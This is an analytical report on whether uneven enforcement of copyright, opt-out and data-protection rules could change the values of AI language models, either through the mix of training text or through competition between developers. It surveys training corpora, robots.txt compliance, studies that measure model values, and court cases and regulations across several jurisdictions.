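# Uneven enforcement of data rights and the values of AI models

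## The argument and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web. Data rights, mainly copyright and data protection, are the legal powers that let authors, publishers and the people described in that text refuse, limit or charge for its use in training. Some developers leave out text that a rights holder has refused them. Others keep it, because the law where they work permits it or because nobody enforces the law. This difference may affect who gets paid, and it could also change which values the most capable models express, either because compliant developers train on a different mix of text or because they fall behind developers who don't comply.

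In July 2023, for example, The New York Times asked Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away, to remove its articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reported that The Atlantic still found many of them in the archive two years later, though a Times spokesperson understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of them. By January 2025 the newspaper's website also had instructions for AI crawlers (programs that fetch web pages in bulk) to stay out.

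By then the articles were already in circulation. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, could draw a sample of 12,800 Times articles from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for their educational value. A developer who trains on FineWeb-Edu as published therefore trains on Times articles. The Swiss universities and supercomputing centre behind Apertus, an open model, used the same collection but removed the Times articles. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe how they checked the instructions that websites gave to AI crawlers in January 2025 and, for every site that refused, deleted its pages from crawls going back to 2013. They estimate that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

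However, dropping a newspaper's website does not remove all of the newspaper's writing. In FineWeb-Edu as published, 0.354% of documents shared fifty consecutive words with text on the Times's site. After Fan and colleagues removed every site that refused crawlers, the figure was still 0.267%. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished.

### How text gets into a model

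A website states its wishes to crawlers in a file called robots.txt. The file lists crawlers by name, and under each name come lines that allow or disallow parts of the site. A crawler looks for its own name and follows the lines beneath it. If its name is missing, it follows the lines marked with an asterisk, and if there are none of those either, it may fetch everything. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, the technical standard for these files, describe the rules as ones that crawlers "are requested to honor" and add that they are "not a form of access authorization". The file blocks nothing by itself. A United States court compared it in December 2025 to a "keep off the grass" sign, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*

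Because the file sets rules for each crawler by name, a publisher can refuse one AI company and admit another, on purpose or by oversight. The press standards body IPTC checked about 500 publishers for its page *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. It found that 41.3% refuse Common Crawl's crawler, 38.1% refuse OpenAI's GPTBot and 13.4% refuse the crawler listed for the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

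Common Crawl matters so much here because developers can use its archive instead of crawling the web themselves. It has collected pages since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually of more than two billion pages. Its crawler follows the robots.txt file in place on the day it visits, so a page collected in 2019 stays in that year's archive even if its owner later blocks the crawler. Skrenta (2025), the organisation's director, writes in *Setting the Record Straight* that Common Crawl cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves pages whose owners refuse crawling out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. It also cannot remove pages from copies that other people have already downloaded.

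Raw crawls are full of duplicates, menus and spam, so developers train on filtered versions. The text a model is finally trained on is its corpus. Google made one called C4 in 2019 from a single Common Crawl snapshot. RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute, followed in 2023, and FineWeb, from Hugging Face, in 2024. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used some filtered form of its data. These filters remove far more text than opt-outs do. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the two versions of FineWeb-Edu keep roughly a third and a tenth of FineWeb. A corpus would therefore be a heavily selected sample of the web even if no one exercised their data rights.

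Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more likely. Apertus was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, with a rising share of mathematics and code towards the end. The resulting model can continue any text but is a poor assistant.

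Post-training is the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then on ratings of its own answers, and many also write principles for it to follow. The Apertus team handled controversial topics separately from ordinary ones during post-training and wrote a charter. Developers do most of their deliberate work on a model's values at this stage, so anything the corpus contributes to those values has to persist through post-training to affect the finished model.

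### Three reasons to leave text out

Copyright, opt-outs and data protection all lead developers to drop text, but they take different things out of a corpus.

Copyright protects the wording of a work but not the facts in it. Whether training on copyrighted work requires a licence depends on the country. Copyright applies even when a page carries no copyright notice, so a developer who dropped everything copyrighted and unlicensed would lose most of the web. The Apertus team filtered computer code by licence, since code licences are easy to read, and kept only code whose licence permits reuse.

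An opt-out is a rights holder's statement that its material may not be used for training. An opt-out system reverses the default by treating silence as permission. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) explains that a European Union copyright exception lets developers copy works for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable form, although lawyers still dispute whether the exception covers AI training. Publishers dislike the arrangement. Lawyers for Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, told Common Crawl in a letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime" (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

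There is also no single agreed way to opt out, so a developer can respect one signal and miss a refusal made through another. IPTC counts at least ten technical methods. Of the sites that refuse GPTBot in robots.txt, only 4% also publish the separate file designed for the European rules. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is a draft of a common standard, which was still unfinished in April 2026.

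Data protection gives rights to the person described in a text, who may be neither its author nor its publisher. It covers information that is already public, so it can apply to a page whose owner is happy to have it used. In practice, complying with it can mean removing very little text. The Apertus team replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers and left the rest of each page in place. Masking email addresses hardly changes the mix of subjects and viewpoints in a corpus, unlike deleting a newspaper's whole archive.

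Whether a developer is "compliant" therefore depends on the rule being applied. A developer that trains on Common Crawl's old files has complied with robots.txt as it stood when Common Crawl collected the pages, but not with the January 2025 versions. From here on, a compliant developer is one that drops the data that the rules under discussion require it to drop.

### What it means to measure a model's values

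In this argument, a model's values are the judgements and preferences in its responses to many prompts. The argument does not depend on whether a model believes anything. Researchers measure these values in several ways, and the choice of method can determine the result.

One way to measure models' values is to give them the questionnaires that social scientists give to people. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models a moral questionnaire and 19 questions from the World Values Survey, such as how far divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They compared the models' answer patterns with those of thousands of people in both countries.

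Favourability is a more political measure. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, then had blinded raters judge which answer was more favourable to the government. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) similarly compares the moral judgements in descriptions of political figures that models wrote in the six official languages of the United Nations.

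Researchers can also study a model's choices instead of its stated opinions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on matters such as careers, money and marriage. For each request, they had models choose from sets of four possible actions, each expressing a different value, such as security or benevolence. They measured a model's values by the proportion of its choices that expressed each one.

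Studies using these methods reach different conclusions about whether Chinese and American models hold different values, which matters later in the argument. Haslett and colleagues found that both groups of models answer more like Americans than like Chinese people. Huang and colleagues found that five American and five Chinese models choose almost identically, with correlations of 0.99 or above for every pair. But Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, asked two models from each country whether they agreed with statements from a debating website, and found that the models reflected the culture of their home country. The 2024 study of political figures also found differences by region.

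Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a Chinese and an American model can give the same advice about a marriage and still describe a party leader differently. The study designs also contribute to it. Negru and colleagues based their main comparison only on statements where the two groups had answered differently, so some difference was guaranteed and only its direction was informative. Huang and colleagues report near-perfect agreement, but they compared ten overall proportions, and two models can match on those while disagreeing about many individual dilemmas. Even the average of 47 American volunteers correlated with the models at 0.99, which suggests that this measure can barely detect differences between groups.

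What models endorse also differs from what they choose. In the same study, models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for the human volunteers. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reviews related work that also finds a gap between stated values and actual choices. The size of the measured gap depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, first forcing a choice between two values and then also accepting "equal" or "depends". For one large Llama model, allowing those answers in the abstract questions raised the match with its choices in dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas allowed them too, the match fell to around zero or below for many models, because the models so often declined to choose.

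Questionnaire results are especially fragile. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, showed that results on the World Values Survey depend significantly on whether the model reasons before answering and how the software picks its words. Khan and Casper (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent closeness to a culture is stable and whether closeness on some issues predicts closeness on others. They concluded that such surveys are unreliable without systematic checks. So anyone claiming that some body of text "changes a model's values" needs to specify the measure and the set-up.

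### The five premises

The argument about data rights rests on five claims.

1. Enforcement is uneven. Some developers drop refused text because they would otherwise face consequences, while others can keep it safely.
2. Compliance removes a non-random part of the corpus. If refusals were scattered evenly over the web, a compliant developer would simply have slightly less of the same text. The claim is that the writing withheld differs from the writing left behind, and that republished copies and substitutes do not make up the difference.
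3. The corpus shapes model values. A change in the mix of text has to show up in the finished model, after post-training, on at least some measure worth caring about.
4. Compliance costs performance. Fan and colleagues call the difference between two otherwise identical models, one trained with the restricted data and one without, the data compliance gap.
5. That cost affects which developers lead. Customers have to notice the difference and act on it, and advantages in money, chips or engineering must not swamp it.

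Premises 1, 2 and 3 imply the composition effect, in which a compliant model changes because its mix of training text changes. If every developer complied, every model would shift, but uneven enforcement makes this a difference between developers. Premises 1, 4 and 5 imply the competition effect, in which people change which models they use because only some developers bear compliance costs.

Some simple bookkeeping keeps the two apart. Pick one measure of values, and let vᵢ be the score of developer i's model and sᵢ the share of all use that goes to that model. The average score that users meet is V = Σ sᵢvᵢ. If both scores and shares change, then

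ΔV = Σ sᵢΔvᵢ + Σ vᵢΔsᵢ + Σ ΔsᵢΔvᵢ

The composition effect appears in the first sum, where the models change and the shares stay fixed. The competition effect appears in the second, where people move between unchanged models. The last sum is the remainder when models change and people move at the same time.

In an invented example, two developers each have half the users. The compliant developer's model scores 60 on some measure and its rival's scores 40, so the average across users is 50. If dropping refused text lowers the compliant model's score from 60 to 57, the average falls to 48.5, even though no users have switched. If the model stays at 60 but the compliant developer's share falls from 50% to 40%, the average falls to 48. With both changes, it falls to 46.8.

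Either effect can occur alone. If the missing text makes no difference to performance, compliant developers keep their customers, but their models may still give different judgments on some matters, since two models can score the same on a science test and describe a government in different tones. If post-training removes whatever the corpus contributed to a model's values, the composition effect disappears, but compliant developers can still lose customers because their models answer medical questions less accurately or cost more to build.

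The competition effect changes the average only if the models that gain users score differently, on the measure in question, from those that lose them. Shares always add up to one, so the changes in them add up to zero. If every model has the same score, the second sum is therefore zero however many people switch. In the example, if both models had started at 50, the compliant developer could have lost every customer without changing the average. The surveys, the dilemmas and the questions about politics give conflicting results on whether Chinese and American models differ in their values.

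## Where data rights are enforced, and how strictly

The first premise is that keeping refused text is dangerous for some developers and safe for others. Statutes alone cannot establish this, because the danger also depends on whether the rights holder could discover and prove the copying, and on how much a court or regulator would then make the developer pay. If p is the probability of a successful claim and D is the cost of losing one, the expected cost of keeping a text is pD plus legal fees, which the developer has to pay even if it wins. When p is near zero, a strict law gives a developer hardly more reason to delete anything than a permissive one.

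Cullen International, a research firm that tracks regulation, compared copyright rules in 14 jurisdictions in 2026. It found that four explicitly allow training on copyrighted material: the European Union, Japan, Singapore and the United States. It found that none of the 14 had a fully working mandatory opt-out. Japan and Singapore have statutory exceptions that apply even if the copyright owner objects, while the main European exception does not apply if the owner objects. The permission in the United States is less explicit, because it rests on a few trial court rulings under a statute that does not mention AI.

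### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining (automated analysis). Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form. Both articles require lawful access to the work. A developer that ignores a valid opt-out loses the Article 4 exception, and the owner can sue it for infringement in a national court.

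German courts have begun to test how this applies to AI. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, for downloading and analysing one of his pictures. *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026), a survey by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled for LAION in December 2025 under both exceptions. The website that hosted the picture prohibited such use in ordinary prose, but the prohibition had no legal effect because Kneschke could not prove that it was machine-readable when LAION fetched the image. The court applied Article 4 only to preparing a dataset and left open whether the exception covers training itself.

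A month earlier, the Munich Regional Court had ruled in a case that GEMA, the German music rights society, brought against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in reply to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics themselves as well as information derived from them. On that view, the model is a copy of the lyrics, and the mining exceptions do not cover it because they permit copying only for analysis. The ruling is under appeal.

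If the Munich ruling survives, a developer could infringe by memorising a work even if its owner never opted out. Owners could also prove their case by prompting the model, without seeing any training records, which raises p considerably. However, models mostly memorise text that appears many times in the corpus, so the ruling protects famous lyrics much better than an obscure blog. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation would bind every member state, has also been asked about copying during training, in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. DLA Piper listed that case as undecided in April 2026.

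Copyright claims depend on owners who are willing to sue. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, adds a public enforcer. Article 53 gives every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market two duties concerning training data:

- The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations.
- It must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

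Providers of open-weight models have both duties too. The European Commission's template for the summary requires a list of the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10% by volume. A large newspaper can therefore learn that a developer scraped its site, but not which articles the developer took, and the owner of a small site may learn nothing from the summary.

According to Recital 106 of the Act, the copyright-policy duty applies wherever the copying for training took place. The EU's legislators included this so that no provider would gain a competitive advantage in the EU from lower copyright standards elsewhere. But recitals explain a law and do not create duties on their own, and copyright is territorial. A developer that copies a French newspaper onto a server in Virginia has not made that copy in the EU. The Act can require the developer to have a policy for complying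 with EU copyright law, but it is doubtful how far that policy must cover copying to which EU copyright law does not apply.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers developers one way to show that they comply. In its copyright chapter, signatories promise not to circumvent paywalls and similar barriers, to follow robots.txt and other established machine-readable signals, and to keep their crawlers off sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistent commercial infringers. They also promise to limit infringing output and to give rights holders a contact for complaints. Not every large developer has signed. The crawling promises cover crawlers that signatories run or have others run for them. It is unclear from these promises what signatories should do with old Common Crawl files from sites that have since refused crawlers. The Apertus team went further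 than the promises require by applying later refusals to old crawls.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, examine models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Act's recitals also rule out a work-by-work check of the training data for copyright compliance, so the Commission will mostly judge policies and summaries. A developer could have an acceptable policy and summary and still hold a lot of text whose owners had refused its use for training.

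One large European penalty connected with training came under competition law. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments it had made to news publishers. Among other breaches, Google had used their content to train its chatbot Bard without telling them.

### The United States

American law has no specific rule for text and data mining. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court decides whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. On the first factor, judges ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose. An author's opt-out makes no difference to the copyright claim, because the developer needs no permission if training is fair use and needs it even from authors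 who did not opt out if it is not. Developers learn whether their training was fair use only years after they have trained the model.

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled in copyright cases about language models in the same week of June 2025. William Alsup ruled first, in a case that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors brought against Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. According to Alsup's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic downloaded at least five million copies of books from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022. It also bought printed books and scanned them.

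Alsup treated these acts separately. In his summary, quoted in Sookman (2025), he called training on the books "exceedingly transformative" and ruled it fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy. Keeping the pirated books in a permanent "central library" was not fair use. A passage on the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) shows that Alsup was inclined to treat piracy of books that were available to buy as infringement, even if the developer trained on them at once and then deleted them. He did not need to decide that, because Anthropic had kept books after deciding not to train on them again.

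Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Chhabria, 2025). Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and training its Llama models on them. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the use was highly transformative but disagreed about market harm. He thought the plaintiffs' potentially strongest argument was "market dilution", meaning that a model trained on novels could help people produce so many competing novels that the originals sell fewer copies, even if the model never repeats a sentence from them. Alsup had compared that complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria thought this argument would often decide such cases, and that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

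Chhabria ruled for Meta because of the evidence before him. In a passage that Sookman reproduces, he wrote that the authors had offered "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all". The case was not a class action, so the ruling settled only those thirteen authors' claims. Developers therefore could not infer from it that the next group of authors would lose.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library. Under American law, the owner of a registered work can claim statutory damages without proving any loss, normally $750 to $30,000 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. With millions of files at issue, potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest known settlement of an American copyright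 case.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. She overruled objections that it was too small and awarded the authors' lawyers just over $101 million of the $187.5 million they had requested. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, which is four times the statutory minimum for damages and 2% of the maximum. AP (2026) reported that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. Some copyright owners opted out and are still suing Anthropic separately. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy its pirated files but not to withdraw or retrain any model.

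As a result, developers will probably buy more books to train future models. Suppose a printed copy costs $20 and a developer caught with a pirated one pays $3,000. Ignoring the cost of scanning, buying is cheaper on average whenever the chance of having to pay exceeds 20/3,000, or about 0.7%. Under Alsup's reasoning, the developer can then train on the purchased copy even if its author objects. Being caught is expensive in the United States, but so far developers have paid mainly for how they obtained their copies, and much less for training without authors' consent.

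#### The first appeal ruling

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is the first decision by an American appeals court on copyright and AI training. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which summarize the points of law in court opinions. Ross Intelligence wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from those opinions. Its contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each pairing a legal question with passages they graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractors took many of the questions from Westlaw headnotes.

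On 29 September 2026, in an opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the trial judge's finding in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not fair use. Ross had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. The court called the use "minimally transformative at best" because training the AI was one step towards a competing service (TechSpot, *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026).

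Commentators disagree about how far the decision applies to chatbots. The opinion notes that Ross's system was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. A general-purpose model learns from millions of sources and does many things that no single source does, so a court could easily find it more transformative than Ross's system. Writing for a group that represents rights holders, Madigan (2026) treats the decision as a warning to chatbot makers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the opposite side, criticizing the decision as a disservice to fair use.

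More troubling for chatbot makers, Ross lost even though its product showed users only public court opinions. So a developer cannot assume that training was fair use just because its model never repeats the training text, at least where its product competes with the source. In that respect, a chatbot that answers questions about today's news is closer to Ross's product than one that helps with programming. The decision binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, though, and courts in New York and California may disagree.

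Ross shut down its platform in 2021, long before it lost the case, citing the cost of the lawsuit (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). For a small developer, legal fees can matter more than p or D.

#### The OpenAI cases in New York

The largest case is still undecided. In April 2025 the federal courts combined a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, including those of The New York Times and the Authors Guild, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The Justice Department is among those supporting OpenAI.

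Publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). If a court counted each as a separate work and awarded the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion, more than five times Anthropic's settlement.

OpenAI's case rests partly on how rarely its models repeat articles. According to the summary of OpenAI's brief in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), an expert for the company found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. This evidence is useful against a claim about copied output, but much less useful against Chhabria's dilution theory, which does not require verbatim copying, or against the reasoning in *Ross*.

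PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) records that the publishers also object to retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches articles while answering a question. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side, told the court that the training was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI might have to pay for live access to news but could still train on the archive. Both sides had filed their final briefs in the authors' case by 24 November, and Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that Stein still had to schedule a hearing.

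### Asia and the United Kingdom

Japan has one of the most permissive statutes. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed anyone to use a work, to the extent necessary, for purposes other than enjoying the thoughts or sentiments it expresses. The article lists data analysis as an example, and commercial developers can rely on it. The permission does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the type and purpose of the work and how the developer uses it.

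Owners cannot trigger the proviso to Article 30-4 simply by objecting, according to 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis could trigger it, and so could evading a technical block on a site whose owner probably plans to sell such a database. Training a model to reproduce a particular artist's expression may fall outside Article 30-4, because enjoyment is then one of the purposes. In August 2026 the government added a principles code on generative AI. The draft it had published for comment was voluntary, and a voluntary code does not change Article 30-4. Under the draft's "comply or explain" approach, developers would follow its principles on transparency and intellectual property or state why they did not.

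Singapore gives owners still less room to refuse. Section 244 of its Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including commercial analysis, and section 187 voids any contract term that excludes this right, so a website cannot use its terms of use to forbid training. The developer still needs lawful access, so it may not break through a paywall, and it may not knowingly copy from a flagrantly infringing site. A newspaper can keep its articles away from a model by enforcing a paywall, but it cannot publish them openly and reserve the training rights.

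In the United Kingdom, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows copying for computational analysis only if the research is non-commercial, so a company that copies protected works there to train a commercial AI model generally needs a licence. The government consulted on adding an exception for commercial use that rights holders could opt out of, but in March 2026 the law firm DLA Piper saw no sign that this would happen soon.

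The first major British case showed that the strict rule may achieve little. Getty Images accused Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, of copying its photographs for training. Some of Stability's staff and contractors worked in Britain, but witnesses testified that all the work ran on cloud servers abroad. Getty could not show that training had taken place in Britain and dropped that claim during the trial. Its remaining argument was that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported. The High Court rejected this in November 2025 because the model did not store or reproduce any of the photographs. Getty has appealed. A week after the ruling, the Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about memorised lyrics, on evidence that the chatbot could recite them.

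India may replace copyright holders' right to refuse AI training with a right to payment. A government proposal would let developers train on any copyrighted work under a mandatory blanket licence and require them to pay royalties through a new collecting body. Cullen International found no timetable for a decision. The royalties would raise developers' costs, which might produce a competition effect, but copyright would have no composition effect because no text would be removed from the corpus.

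China's copyright law has no exception for text and data mining, and none of its fair dealing exceptions expressly covers training. On paper, it is therefore less favourable to developers than Japan's or Singapore's. The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI also require providers of services to the public to use training data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property. The cyberspace administration, which also polices political content, enforces these measures. DLA Piper considers Chinese plaintiffs relatively well placed because they may be able to sue even over training done abroad.

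Chinese courts have so far been more lenient than the statute. In December 2024 the Hangzhou Intermediate Court ruled on a platform whose users had trained an image generator to reproduce Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court held the platform liable for helping them infringe and awarded 30,000 yuan, or about $4,000. It also commented that training could count as fair dealing if there is no evidence that the developer aims to use a work's original expression, interferes with the work's normal use or unreasonably harms its owner, which is close to the Japanese rule. However, Chinese courts do not have to follow earlier decisions, and two cases that test the issue more directly were pending in April 2026. Artists were suing the social media platform Xiaohongshu over its painting model, and the streaming company iQIYI was suing the developer MiniMax over films and television shows.

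Copyright owners in China, like those in the West, have a statute to rely on and are using it. But they have not yet obtained a judgment or settlement large enough to deter a developer. China caps statutory damages at 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, and no known payment there comes close to Anthropic's.

### Data protection as a second source of refusals

In Europe, the people described in a text can also object to its use. Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them this right when a developer relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires the developer to weigh its interests against theirs. Developers who train on personal data usually rely on this basis. Article 17 lets people demand erasure in certain cases. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

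These rights work best on platforms with user accounts. Before Meta began training on public Facebook and Instagram posts by European adults in 2025, it gave users a form for objecting. A consumer group asked the Cologne Higher Regional Court to stop the training, and the court refused. In 2024 the social network X agreed to stop using certain European users' posts to train its model Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court. On the open web, a developer may have no practical way to find every page that mentions a person who objects.

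Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, and OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Data protection law therefore gives Europeans real power to refuse the use of their data for training, but the text this removes is mainly social media posts and personal details.

### The rules side by side

The last column gives the largest known penalty or payment connected with training data, where there is one.

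| Jurisdiction | Rule on training | Can an owner opt out? | Enforcer | Largest known penalty or payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, copyright | Mining exceptions, though their application to training itself is unsettled | Yes, by a machine-readable reservation, except against scientific research | Owners, in national courts | No large award known; France's €250 million competition fine on Google was partly about training |
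| European Union, AI Act | Copyright policy and public training summary | The policy must respect copyright opt-outs | European Commission, since August 2026 | None known; ceiling of 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| European Union, data protection | Needs a legal basis, usually legitimate interests | Individuals can object | National data protection authorities | €15 million fine on OpenAI in Italy, which it contested |
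| United States | Fair use, case by case | No statutory opt-out | Owners, in federal courts | $1.5 billion settlement by Anthropic, over pirated books |
| Japan | Allowed unless it unreasonably prejudices the owner | No, though technical blocks can matter | Owners, in court | None known |
| Singapore | Allowed with lawful access | No, and contracts cannot exclude it | Owners, in court | None known |
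| United Kingdom | Exception for non-commercial research only | Commercial copying needs a licence | Owners, in court | None known; Getty dropped its training claim |
| India | Undecided; proposal for a compulsory paid licence | Not under the proposal | A collecting body, under the proposal | None known |
| China | No express exception; one court comment favours training | No formal system | Owners and the cyberspace administration | 30,000 yuan in the Ultraman case |

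Stricter rules have not led to larger payments. Developers have made the largest payments in the United States, where the only two rulings on fair use and language models favoured training, while Britain's much stricter statute has cost them little. The American payments were larger because plaintiffs could claim statutory damages, bring class actions and obtain evidence of piracy in court.

Enforcement is therefore uneven, so the first premise holds, but much of it does not push developers to delete text whose owners refuse to let it be used for training. American developers can avoid the most expensive known liability by buying the books they train on, and India's proposal would have developers pay royalties. Among the jurisdictions compared here, only the EU combines a general right to opt out of commercial training with a regulator that can fine developers for failing to respect it. Any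 composition effect caused by the law itself should appear first in models whose developers apply the European opt-out to their whole corpus.

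## Which developers comply, and how others avoid the rules

The public record on respecting refusals is mixed for both Western and Chinese developers. Some American companies have declined the European copyright rules, at least one Chinese company's crawler obeys robots.txt, and developers in both countries have trained on pirated books.

### Who signed the European code

The signatories to the copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice show which developers say they will follow robots.txt, because signing it means promising to do so. Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

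Two large American developers rejected the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Both companies must still meet the AI Act's copyright duties and show that they do so in some other way.

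No major Chinese developer is on the list either. This may have little to do with copyright, because Chinese model developers also did not sign a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta signed. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) suggests that signing would help them sell in Europe, but that expanding there could conflict with Chinese limits on sending advanced models abroad.

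### What crawlers do when a site refuses them

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) logged crawler visits to 36 websites at Duke University over 40 days. On one busy site, they ran an experiment, replacing the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter one. The original file disallowed only three parts of the site. The second requested a 30-second delay between pages, the third disallowed everything except one directory, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two files exempted eight search crawlers, including Google's and Baidu's.

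Under the full ban, a crawler may fetch only the robots.txt file. The crawler's score is therefore its requests for that file divided by all its requests. A crawler that requests robots.txt once and then fetches nine pages scores 10%.

Obedience fell as the rules became stricter. The average score was 62% for the delay, 31% when one directory stayed open and 26% for the full ban. These averages include a lot of obscure software, though, and the crawlers of well-known AI developers differed widely:

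| Crawler | Operator | Does the operator promise to obey? | Score with one directory open | Score under the full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI (US) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI (US) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic (US) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon (US) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple (US) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance (China) | No | 0% | 3% |
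| PetalBot | Huawei (China) | Yes | 64% | 100% |

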